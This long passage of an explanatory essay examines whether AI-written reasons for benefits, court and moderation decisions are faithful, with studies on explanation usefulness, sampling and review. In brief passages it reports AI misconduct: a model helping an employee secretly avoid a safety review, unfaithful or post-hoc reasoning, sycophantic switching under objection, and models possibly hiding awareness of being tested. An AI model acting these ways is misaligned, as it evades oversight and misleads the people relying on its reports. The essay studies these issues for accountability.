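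Written reasoning can also be wrong without any planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. If an agency lets a model choose which of several grounds to put in a letter, the order of the grounds could similarly affect the choice.

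### Predicting the next decision

A claimant who understands why she was refused should be better able to predict what would have happened if her file had been different. Researchers can test this by asking a reader to predict a model's decision on a changed case, with and without the model's explanation of its decision on the original case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation and distinguishes it from predicting the decision on the original case.

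The most encouraging results come from Mayne and colleagues. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on short descriptions of people. The models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit. Five other models, acting as readers, predicted what each tested model would decide about a similar person who differed in at most two facts.

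If *a* is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *b* the share with it, the score is

(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

Suppose readers get 75 of 100 predictions right without the explanation and 82 with it. The explanation has eliminated a net 7 of their 25 mistakes, for a score of 28 percent. The models tested scored between 11 and 36.5 percent, so each model's explanations were somewhat useful overall.

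Explanations from other models were nearly as useful. When the researchers replaced a GPT-5 model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the score fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. The small difference is some evidence that a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models lack. Still, a sensible explanation from another model provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. Such explanations work well when the first model decides for ordinary reasons, but they should work badly when it doesn't.

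Some explanations were seriously misleading. In roughly 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. In a task about predicting people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common when the changed fact was education or occupation, but not when it was race or sex. This suggests that models often describe complicated judgments poorly and are not simply concealing bias.

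In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a prediction test with both people and models as readers. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

Karvonen and colleagues got less encouraging results. They had a model search thousands of real conversations for unexpected behavior and run 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause of each example. In one case, a model had helped an employee secretly avoid a safety review because its standing instructions were to be "direct, honest, and bold." For such odd behavior, the models' ordinary explanations did not help readers predict the effect of a change.

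The two results are compatible because Mayne and colleagues studied routine judgments about people with a fixed list of characteristics, while Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and surprises. A model's explanation is probably a fair guide to a routine refusal but a poor guide to a bizarre one, which is when the person most needs it. The agency's own instructions to the model may also cause such a refusal, and a letter that discusses only the claimant's file will not reveal them.

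### Training models to report their reasons

Models can learn to describe their decisions better. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters. The training examples showed each character's choices but not the preferences behind them, such as how much Macbeth cared about a condo's ceiling height. When the researchers asked the model how much weight it was giving each feature, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it actually used.

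The researchers then trained the model on examples of accurate reports. The correlation rose to 0.74 for characters whose reports were not among those examples. It also rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for characters whose preferences the researchers had never taught the model. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than reciting particular weights.

Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their experiments to train two of Alibaba's Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would have changed their behavior. Both models improved substantially, including on kinds of cases they had not trained on, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that judged from the conversation alone.

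Training the same models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations became more specific and confident but were often wrong. They helped weak readers but misled strong ones, who did better with only the conversation. A benefits agency could easily mistake such explanations for an improvement, because its letters would name particular facts and even describe what would have changed the result.

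Researchers disagree about whether a trained model has special access to its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues found no such access, since a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behavior as well as the first model did. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that models explain themselves more accurately than other models can. The answer matters more to scientists than to a claimant, who needs an accurate reason wherever it comes from. If Karvonen and colleagues are right, an outside auditor could train a separate model to predict an agency's decisions instead of relying on the agency's model to explain itself.

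### People misreport their reasons too

Officials' own reasons are an imperfect standard for judging a model's. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People can be unaware that something influenced them, even strongly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked why they acted as they did name whatever seems a plausible cause. If models do the same, that would explain why another model's explanation is nearly as useful as a model's own.

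*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) pursued this line of work with a method called choice blindness. In the first such experiment, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants reported only 13 percent of the swaps. In most of the other cases, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

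*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that some of the reasons people gave for swapped choices cited features found only in the face they had not chosen. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons people gave for swapped and genuine choices also did not differ significantly in how certain, specific or emotional they were. So in people too, a reason's confidence and detail are weak evidence that it is true.

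These experiments make people look worse than they usually are. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found signs, including pupil changes, that people detect some swaps without reporting them. The participants also had little at stake and chose between strangers' faces. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) used a more favorable setting, asking people how much weight they had given each feature when choosing between options. Their answers correlated with the weights that best fit their choices at an average of 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study. GPT-4o's 0.74 after training falls within that range, though it was reporting the preferences of fictional characters.

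The law has long accepted the risk that an official's stated reasons don't reflect how the official decided, so it would be unreasonable to reject a model's reasons merely because they sometimes have the same fault. That doesn't excuse an agency that never checks them. An agency can't make an official forget that a claimant's English was poor and decide the claim again, but it can remove that detail from the file and rerun the model overnight to see whether the decision changes.

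A language model that has to explain a scoring program's refusal is in much the same position as the participant holding the wrong photograph. Unless the program also gives the model the factors that lowered the score, its letter can state the real reasons only by luck.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for the real reasons inside a model. As it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers try to translate with several tools. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into labeled features. A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about them.

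Karvonen and colleagues tested all three tools. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked whether a specific edit would change the other model's behavior. It could use one of the tools up to five times before answering. It predicted no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone, and the same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tools usually detected both the suspected cause and the behavior, but not the connection between them. When an edit changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit only 0.6 percent of the time. In the benefits example, such a tool might show that the model had detected the halting English and was heading toward a refusal. That would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show that the English led to the refusal.

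The same kinds of tools have worked better on models that researchers had trained to hide something. The activations of those models often contain a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. An ordinary refusal provides no such clue, because everything that might have caused it is already in the file.

Internal evidence may be more useful for explaining a pattern across many decisions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* traced the penalty for disabled candidates to alignment, the training that makes models behave as their developers want. This training moved the models' internal representation of disability toward lower odds of being hired. Such a finding could lead a developer to change the training, but it can't establish why a model rejected a particular candidate.

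*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to methods it could test on practical tasks. Anthropic has used internal tools to examine, for example, whether one of its models was reasoning about its grader, but Karvonen and colleagues note that the company mostly hedged about how much to trust the results.

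The test by Karvonen and colleagues was deliberately artificial, because anyone who can run a model can make the edit and see what happens. They think internal tools matter most for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognized, without saying so, that it was being tested. Most questions about a refused claim are easier to answer. The agency may not have access to a commercial model's activations, but it can rewrite the covering letter and run the file again. A full investigation of one unexpected behavior cost Karvonen and colleagues $1 to $2.

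## Experiments on whether having to give reasons changes the decision

A reason that conceals how someone decided may still have done some good if having to write it changed the decision. Researchers can test whether writing reasons changes decisions by having some people write them before deciding and comparing their decisions with those of people who did not.

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, ran such an experiment with judges attending a training college in Zhejiang Province, China. The judges read about a poor man who hit someone with his motorcycle while rushing his pregnant wife to the hospital. The victim spent 56 days in the hospital and lost more income than the man could easily repay. The law required full compensation, but sympathy for the man was a reason to award less.

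Every judge wrote reasons, but Liu randomly assigned some to write them before the verdict and others afterwards. Of those who wrote first, 65 percent ordered full compensation, compared with 32 percent of those who decided first. The judges who decided first were also more confident (69 percent against 56 percent), and Liu suspects they had persuaded themselves that their verdicts were right. With either order, the file contains a verdict and reasons, so a reviewer couldn't tell which judges had written their reasons first.

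It is debatable whether full compensation was the better outcome, so another of Liu's experiments, with 145 judges, is more informative. A woman chased three men who had robbed her and hit their motorcycle with her car, fatally injuring one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond self-defense and, if so, how long her sentence should be. Some of them also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, which had no bearing on the question. These were the average sentences, in years:

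| Procedure | Judges who read about the bribe | Other judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

When judges wrote their reasons first, the effect of the bribe fell from about 16 months to four. In a separate theft case, Liu added a fact that should affect the sentence, a recent prison term for the same crime. It lengthened sentences by about a year under all three procedures, so writing didn't simply make judges ignore what they had read about the defendant.

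Each group had only around two dozen judges, and the evidence that writing narrowed the gap was only marginally significant. Waiting one minute worked about as well as writing, which suggests that the benefit came from thinking. But the judges who decided directly took only about three and a half minutes on average, so an extra minute was a large increase. An extra minute would probably help a referee less after a five-hour hearing.

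Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, also tested what happens when judges delegate the writing, as many do to law clerks, and found that delegation reinforced their bias. This is worrying for a court in Shenzhen described by Liu and Li (2025) in *How do judges use large language models?* Judges there make an initial decision, a language model writes reasons for it, and the judges revise the text, though they can still change their minds while revising.

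*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on people who have to justify their judgments to others. Having to justify a judgment can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or amplify it, depending on the conditions. It helps most when people know before they make up their minds that they will have to explain themselves. People who find out afterwards tend to defend the view they already hold.

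### When an opinion "won't write"

Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write." *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) quotes Judge Alvin Rubin's explanation of the phrase: "we cannot prepare an opinion reaching the desired result in acceptable professional form."

Suppose a judge leans toward the wrong outcome. Justifying the right one would take her three hours, because the evidence and earlier cases support it. Justifying the wrong one would take six, because she would have to explain away a medical report and distinguish two precedents. Around the fourth hour, she may realize that the report is correct, or simply tire of arguing against it. The extra work helps her notice the mistake and gives her an incentive to correct it.

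This works only if the judge writes the opinion herself and can still change the outcome. A language model might write an opinion for either outcome in two minutes. Its argument for the wrong outcome may well be weaker, but the judge has to notice that by reading it, because the wrong opinion no longer takes her more work than the right one.

The difficulty of justifying a bad decision in writing does not always prevent it. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave U.S. federal judges an appeal from an international tribunal and varied legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The rate at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. The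 experiment had only 32 judges, but each spent 55 minutes on the case, far longer than Liu's judges did.

The experiment shows that experienced judges can write respectable reasons for a decision that something else influenced. It doesn't show what writing the reasons first would have done because, according to Liu, those judges wrote theirs only after reaching a verdict. Similarly, Liu and Li found in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019) that Chinese judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify biased decisions.

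Having to write out reasons can also make a decision worse. Oldfather draws on psychological research to argue that this happens mainly with complicated factual judgments that people find hard to put into words. A referee might rightly distrust a witness without being able to say why, and then rule in the witness's favor because that ruling is easier to explain.

### Arguing for the opposite outcome

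When a model writes the reasons for a decision, they are less useful the better the model is at justifying wrong decisions. A reversal test would measure this. Researchers would take cases with a known right answer and have a model write one justification for the right outcome and another for the opposite outcome, using the same file. Readers would see both and pick the one that supports the right outcome. If they picked correctly in about 50 of 100 cases, they would have done no better than chance. If they picked correctly in 90, the reasons would be a useful check on the decision, whether or not they reflected how it was actually made.

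Nobody seems to have published such a test with people reading official decisions. The closest study, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), also used models as readers. Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 versions of various models acted as judges.

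In one experiment, a judge model decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again from scratch after reading an argument for the other side written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. With their larger reasoning budgets, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro switched sides in 7 percent of trials and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, also in its reasoning mode, switched in 93 percent.

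The quality of the advocate still mattered when the judge models read both sides. Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits counted. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge model.

Experienced judges had disagreed about these cases, so a model that switched sides wasn't necessarily wrong. Decisions in routine cases are probably harder to reverse. If a claimant's payslip is in the file, a model arguing for refusal has to either falsely claim that it is missing, which anyone with the file can check, or find another ground. But if an agency demands 20 or 30 documents, the model has plenty of other grounds to try.

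### How much a convincing reason reduces the chance of error

In an example with invented numbers, an agency makes 1,000 decisions and gets 80 wrong by its own rules. A reader finds the reasons convincing for 95 percent of the right decisions. How much she learns from a convincing reason depends on how often wrong decisions have one too. The table compares a fluent model, which writes convincing reasons for 90 percent of wrong decisions, with a struggling writer, who does so for 40 percent.

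| | Fluent model | Struggling writer |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions with convincing reasons | 874 | 874 |
| Wrong decisions with convincing reasons | 72 | 32 |
| Error rate when the reasons are convincing | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Right decisions with unconvincing reasons | 46 | 46 |
| Wrong decisions with unconvincing reasons | 8 | 48 |
| Error rate when the reasons are unconvincing | 15% | 51% |

A convincing letter from the fluent model barely lowers the chance of error, from 8 to 7.6 percent, whereas one from the struggling writer lowers it to 3.5 percent. The general rule is

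odds of error after reading = odds before × (share of wrong decisions with convincing reasons / share of right decisions with them).

The odds start at 80 to 920, or about 0.087. Multiplying them by 0.90/0.95 gives 0.082, and multiplying them by 0.40/0.95 gives 0.037. If the two shares are equal, a convincing letter is no evidence that the decision is right.

The agency loses even more from having fewer unconvincing letters to recheck. If a supervisor rechecked only the struggling writer's 94 unconvincing letters, she would find 48 of the 80 mistakes. She would find only 8 by rechecking the fluent model's 54 unconvincing letters.

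A reversal test could help estimate these shares, but it might understate how convincing the model's mistakes are in practice, because the model is told to defend an outcome it may have no grounds for. When the model makes a mistake of its own, something in the file has often misled it, and that may mislead the reader too.

### Whether reasoning first helps models

In early tests on arithmetic and logic, models were more accurate when they wrote out their steps first. The evidence on legal decisions is less direct.

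Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models, in contrast to its effect on people.

The models may have had less bias to correct. When told to follow the law, they largely ignored whether the result was just, so sympathy had little effect on their decisions, whereas Liu's judges had to resist it. *Judge AI* (2026) also found that language models tended to stick to the law, while human judges were more likely to rule for sympathetic defendants. But models that ignore a sympathetic story may still have other biases, such as favoring a loan applicant with fluent English.

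Suttle and Lillis compared models that reasoned more with models that reasoned less, which is related to the question of order but not the same. Among the large commercial models, judges that reasoned more were less susceptible to the better advocate in five of six comparisons, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The results for consistency were mixed. When the researchers swapped the order in which the two parties and their arguments appeared, GPT-5-nano changed its decision in 58 percent of trials with minimal reasoning and 31 percent with more. DeepSeek's reasoning model, however, changed its decision in 24 percent of trials, compared with 16 percent for the company's ordinary chat model. Occasionally, a model's choice of winner also seemed to contradict the reasoning it had just given.

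### Having to cite the rule

Some content-moderation models have to apply a written policy and identify the rule that a post breaks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a platform's policy and the post, then gives its reasoning and a verdict. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends it where high-quality, explainable labels matter more than speed. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that can cite the violated categories before the verdict. The model in *LPG* (2026) has to give the number of each violated rule, as in "unsafe, policy 4."

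In OpenAI's own test, a model gets credit only if it classifies a text correctly under every policy supplied, according to OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 43.2 percent. These scores understate how often the models are right on a single policy. A model with an 86 percent chance of being right on each of five policies would get all five right only 47 percent of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

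Citing the right rule is harder than reaching the right verdict, because a model can correctly remove a post but cite the wrong rule. Training can make the citations more accurate. *GSPR* (2025) reports that a model trained to reason from safety policies was more than 45 percent better at naming the violated category than earlier models trained with similar methods.

Giving a model the detailed rules changes its decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. When the models had the detailed rules as well as a short description of each label, they flagged roughly half as many posts, which brought them closer to human reviewers. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 found 67 percent of the rule-breaking posts in a random sample, compared with 12 percent for Bluesky's system. But only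 55 percent of the posts Gemini flagged broke the rules, while Bluesky's system flagged no posts that followed the rules in that sample.

Having to cite a rule constrains a decision less than having to read the policy does. Majumdar and colleagues also asked models to justify their verdicts and quote the supporting passages. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 cited much the same rules when they agreed, but the overlap fell when they disagreed. When Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen considered it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions.

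This is close to an unplanned reversal test, because the models could cite a real clause for opposite verdicts on the same post. A platform that has to cite a clause can't remove a post for a reason missing from its policy, but a long policy usually has clauses that can support either verdict. The version of Bluesky's policy that the models received had 177 rules. Researchers could test whether having to cite a clause changes any verdicts by running the same posts with and without that requirement.

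### Having to face an objection

Having to give reasons may make people decide more carefully because writing makes them think, or because they expect someone to object. Liu's results mostly support the first explanation, since a silent minute did about as well as writing. In another experiment, Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their anonymized decisions and reasoning, which had no detectable effect. But the students could hardly embarrass an anonymous judge and had no power to reverse the decision, so they were a poor substitute for an appeals court.

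An audience with power over the decision-maker can also do harm. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising-agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information. A benefits officer whose supervisor questions every payment but no refusals might likewise learn to refuse claims.

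A model can benefit from reasoning even if nobody reads it. The possibility of an appeal might make an official more careful, but it can't affect a model in that way. Appeals will improve the model's decisions only if the agency sets up a way for them to do so, such as using successful appeals to correct the model.

Models do respond to direct objections, but not always because the objections are good. Suttle and Lillis showed models their own earlier decision, followed by a user's argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, switched in 55 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent when it read an opposing argument without seeing its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 became slightly less likely to switch. The researchers attribute Claude's result to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. If an agency used such a model to review complaints about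 its own refusals, some claimants might win mainly because they complained, while others with equally good claims who didn't complain would still be refused.

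## Reviewing a sample in place of every reason

An agency that waits for complaints corrects mistakes only for the people who complain. According to Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer in *The New Due Process*, Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied American welfare programs, argued in the early 1970s that appeals could not make such programs accurate. Appeals depend on claimants who know the rules and can gather evidence, but Mashaw did not think the typical claimant was "an adversary in any realistic sense." In a 1965 study of several hundred people who had been denied aid, only two knew enough about hearings to use one.

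Mashaw wanted to make accuracy the agency's own responsibility. The agency would set standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, keep checking its decisions against them, and respond to recurring mistakes with training or more staff. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended such systems in 1973 based on his work.

Citron made a similar argument about software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts have decided how much procedure a person is due by weighing what the person could lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost the government. Citron thinks this test handles automated systems badly, because working out a program's logic has a high one-time cost while the benefit grows with every wrong decision it helps correct. If an expert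 audit costs $200,000, no court would order one over a single $2,000 payment. But if a fault in the program has cost 10,000 people $2,000 each, the audit could recover $20 million. She proposes that official investigation and quality control replace some of the adversarial procedures that automation has made ineffective.

ACUS renewed its advice in December 2021 with Recommendation 2021-10. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), an essay by the three people whose research prompted the recommendation, lists ways an agency might choose cases for review: drawing them at random, picking those with particular features, or checking every decision. ACUS also says agencies should disclose how their quality systems work and consider publishing the data with identities removed, but its recommendations are not binding.

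None of these proposals would abolish individual reasons. But if a model can write ten million convincing letters that give little evidence of whether its decisions are right, checking a few thousand decisions properly may seem a better use of the money.

### How many cases to check

Suppose the system that decides ten million cases a year gets about 8 percent wrong under the program's own rules, and the agency wants to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. The number of randomly chosen cases it has to check is

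*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² = 3.84 × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.01² ≈ 2,830,

where *p* is the expected error rate, *d* is the margin and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 percent confidence. At a full hour per case, that is less than two people's work for a year. Spending just ten minutes on every case would take more than 830 people.

The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions. A correction for the total, *N*, divides *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*, which makes little difference unless the agency is small:

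| Decisions a year | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,200 |
| 100,000 | 2,750 |
| 1 million | 2,820 |
| 10 million | 2,830 |

A case drawn at random has an 8 percent chance of being wrong whether it comes from ten thousand cases or ten million. The total matters only when the sample is a large share of it. Greater precision costs more money, since halving the margin of error to half a percentage point would quadruple the sample to about 11,300 cases.

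A random sample also includes cases that nobody appeals, such as when a claimant gives up or the agency pays someone it shouldn't have. But a large sample doesn't correct for lenient reviewers, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals showed.

### What a sample misses

If reviewers check 3,000 cases and find no errors, the system may still be making thousands of them. With an error rate of *p*, the probability of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the agency can rule out only error rates above about 0.1 percent, which would be 10,000 wrong decisions in ten million cases.

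A sample can also miss errors that affect a small group. Suppose 10,000 applicants, or 0.1 percent, prove their age with a foreign birth certificate, and the model wrongly refuses 6,000 of them because it swaps the day and the month. A sample of 3,000 would include about three of these applicants on average, and about one sample in twenty would include none. The 6,000 mistakes would add 0.06 percentage points to the overall error rate, far less than the one-point margin of error.

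Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the cases into groups first and drawing separately from each:

| Group | Cases | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign birth certificate | 10,000 | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,990,000 | 2,600 | 208 | 8% |

Now the agency knows the first group's error rate to within about five points, and has lost almost no precision on the rest. To get the overall rate, it must weight each group by its real size: 0.001 × 60% + 0.999 × 8% ≈ 8.05%. Dividing the 448 errors by 3,000 would give 15 percent, which is far too high.

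Someone has to think of the groups, though, and checking 400 cases in each of 50 groups would take 20,000 hours at an hour per case. The agency could use complaints to choose some groups, and choose others with the kind of automated search that found unstated influences in loan decisions.

Small groups matter more when a model decides, because a model that misreads a date format will tend to misread it in every similar file. The overall error rate can then be 8 percent while decisions are near-perfect for most people and terrible for a few groups.

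Each case in a sample of 3,000 represents about 3,300 of the ten million files. One advantage of clustering is that if a reviewer finds a misread date in the sample, the agency can search all the files for the same date format.

It also makes convenient sampling risky. If reviewers pull files in batches of ten from the same employer, the files in a batch may all be right or all be wrong. Statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the batch size and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a batch are. With batches of ten and a *ρ* of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7. The 2,830 files then give about the same precision as 765 drawn singly, and the margin nearly doubles to 1.9 points. An update to the model causes a similar problem, because a sample from before the update may be a poor guide to decisions after it.

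### What reviewers should check

An ordinary quality review checks whether the decision was right. A review can also test the reasons, which few of the agencies and companies described so far have done. The reviewer should decide the case from the file before reading the letter, so that a fluent letter doesn't sway her.

Suppose an agency refuses a woman a hardship payment because her March payslip is missing, and its letter cites a rule requiring payslips. The reviewer first looks for the payslip in the file, then checks that the rule applies to the claimant, who may be self-employed and have no payslips. Finally, the agency applies the counterfactual test by adding a payslip to a copy of the file and rerunning the model to see whether the outcome changes.

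That last check needs some care when there are several grounds. If the woman also has savings above the limit, adding the payslip changes nothing, even though both grounds are real. So the agency should first correct every ground in the letter together. If the model still refuses her, the letter has left something out. If it now pays her, the agency can put the defects back one at a time. A ground that is enough for refusal by itself deserves its place in the letter, and one that never makes a difference is padding. (Some grounds count only in combination, so the agency should also try putting them back in pairs.)

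Reviewing about 1,070 refusals would be enough to estimate the share of letters that pass to within three percentage points, whatever that share is. The computing would cost around $2,000 at the price Karvonen and colleagues paid per investigation, and the reviewers' time would be extra. If an official had made the decision, the agency could give the altered file to a second official, but that would test how consistent the office is and wouldn't show why the first official refused.

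Reviewers also disagree with one another. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomized trial with food-safety inspectors in King County, Washington. Half of the inspectors spent more than four months in a peer-review program, in which they visited restaurants in pairs, scored the same kitchen separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60 percent of the time. The health department used the disagreements to identify confusing parts of the code, which it discussed at weekly training sessions. Across more than 28,000 solo inspections, inspectors in the program recorded 17 to 19 percent more violations than the others, and their scores seemed to vary less between inspectors.

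Citing more violations does not necessarily make inspections more accurate. Still, the program changed what inspectors did when they worked alone, while the Board's memoranda to judges had no such visible effect. The inspectors saw the same evidence as their reviewers and could argue back, and the scores did not feed into an accuracy rate that the department had to defend to Congress. An agency that samples decisions could copy part of the program by giving some files to two reviewers and publishing how often they disagree.

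### Letting software do most of the checking

A second model could review all ten million decisions, but its verdicts will contain mistakes of their own. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2023, uses a small human-checked sample to correct for them:

estimated error rate = machine's rate over all cases + average of (human verdict − machine verdict) in the sample,

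where a verdict is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, the reviewing model flags errors in 5 percent of the ten million decisions. People then check 1,000 decisions chosen at random. Both they and the model find an error in 45 of these, only the model does in 5, and only the people do in 35. The people's rate is therefore higher than the model's by (35 − 5)/1,000, or 3 percentage points, so the estimated error rate for all ten million decisions is 5 + 3 = 8 percent.

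The people could have reached 8 percent on their own, since they found 80 errors in 1,000 cases, but adding the model's verdicts makes the estimate more precise. The human and model verdicts match in 960 of the cases, so the differences between them vary less than the human verdicts do, and the margin of error shrinks from 1.7 points to 1.2. A one-point margin would take about 1,500 human checks instead of 2,830. With a better reviewing model that missed only 10 of the 80 errors and still raised 5 false alarms, it would take about 575.

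The estimate stays unbiased even if the reviewing model is poor, because the human sample measures the model's error. A useless model adds noise, though, and the basic method can then be less precise than using the human sample alone.

But an agency will also want to use the flags to find decisions it should reopen, and errors the reviewing model misses will not be flagged. In the example, it missed 35 of every 80 errors, which comes to 350,000 wrong decisions a year. Many of these may be errors that the deciding model and the reviewing model both make. If both misread foreign dates, the reviewing model will approve the refusals that result. Using a model from another company may help, though two models trained on much the same text can have the same weaknesses.

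If the agency's staff checked only the flagged cases, they would never see the errors that the reviewing model missed. They would confirm 45 of the 50 flags and conclude that the model was 90 percent right. Some of the human checks therefore have to cover decisions that the model passed, and the people doing the checks shouldn't know its verdict.

A court in Los Angeles is trying out an AI tool to check every request for a default judgment, in which a creditor wins because the debtor never responded. Its staff attorneys review about 30,000 of these requests a year, with a few minutes for each, and still miss errors. Marcus and colleagues report that the tool has proved highly accurate at checking whether creditors filed the documents California requires, and that the court had begun using it in live cases by summer 2026. They think it may make the staff review unnecessary. Checking for required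 documents is a good task for software, but if nobody reads a random sample of the files, the court will have no way of learning when the tool goes wrong.

### Social Security's data and its error-checking software

The U.S. Social Security Administration has been using decision data to look for errors longer than most agencies have. It processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. People whose claims are denied can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and then go to the agency's Appeals Council.

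*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Appeals Council's office began. It is an insider's account, since co-author Gerald Ray had helped to run the office. Analysts there used to write up possible errors in free-form notes. The office replaced these with an electronic form that took analysts through a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision and recorded each answer.

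Staff could now count the reasons cases were remanded. They made color-coded tables of these reasons for different courts and hearing offices, and carried out "focused reviews" of how particular judges applied the rules. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had picked up shortcuts that skipped a required step but usually gave the right answer. The office responded with training and hundreds of changes to its procedural guidance.

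If reasons are recorded as fixed answers to fixed questions, reviewers can count them and see when one office keeps making the same mistake. An agency whose model writes a different letter for every claimant should therefore also store the ground for each decision in a way that lets the agency count how often each ground is used.

The program also included sampling. Since fiscal year 2011, the agency has reviewed a random sample of awards before paying them (1.6 percent of awards in 2014 and 2015), according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). No claimant would appeal an award, so sampling is one of the few ways to find mistaken awards. The agency also samples decisions that nobody appealed.

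The agency's best-known tool, Insight, checks the text of a decision for about 30 kinds of problem. For example, it can compare an age-related rule cited in the decision with the claimant's date of birth, but it doesn't suggest an outcome. Judges' staff can run it on drafts, and appeals analysts run it on decisions already issued.

The agency's own study of about 50,000 appeals-level cases was favorable to Insight. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. Adjudicators sent back 12.6 percent of the users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5 percent of the others'. However, analysts chose whether to use Insight, and used it 55 to 60 percent of the time. The more careful analysts may have been more likely to use it.

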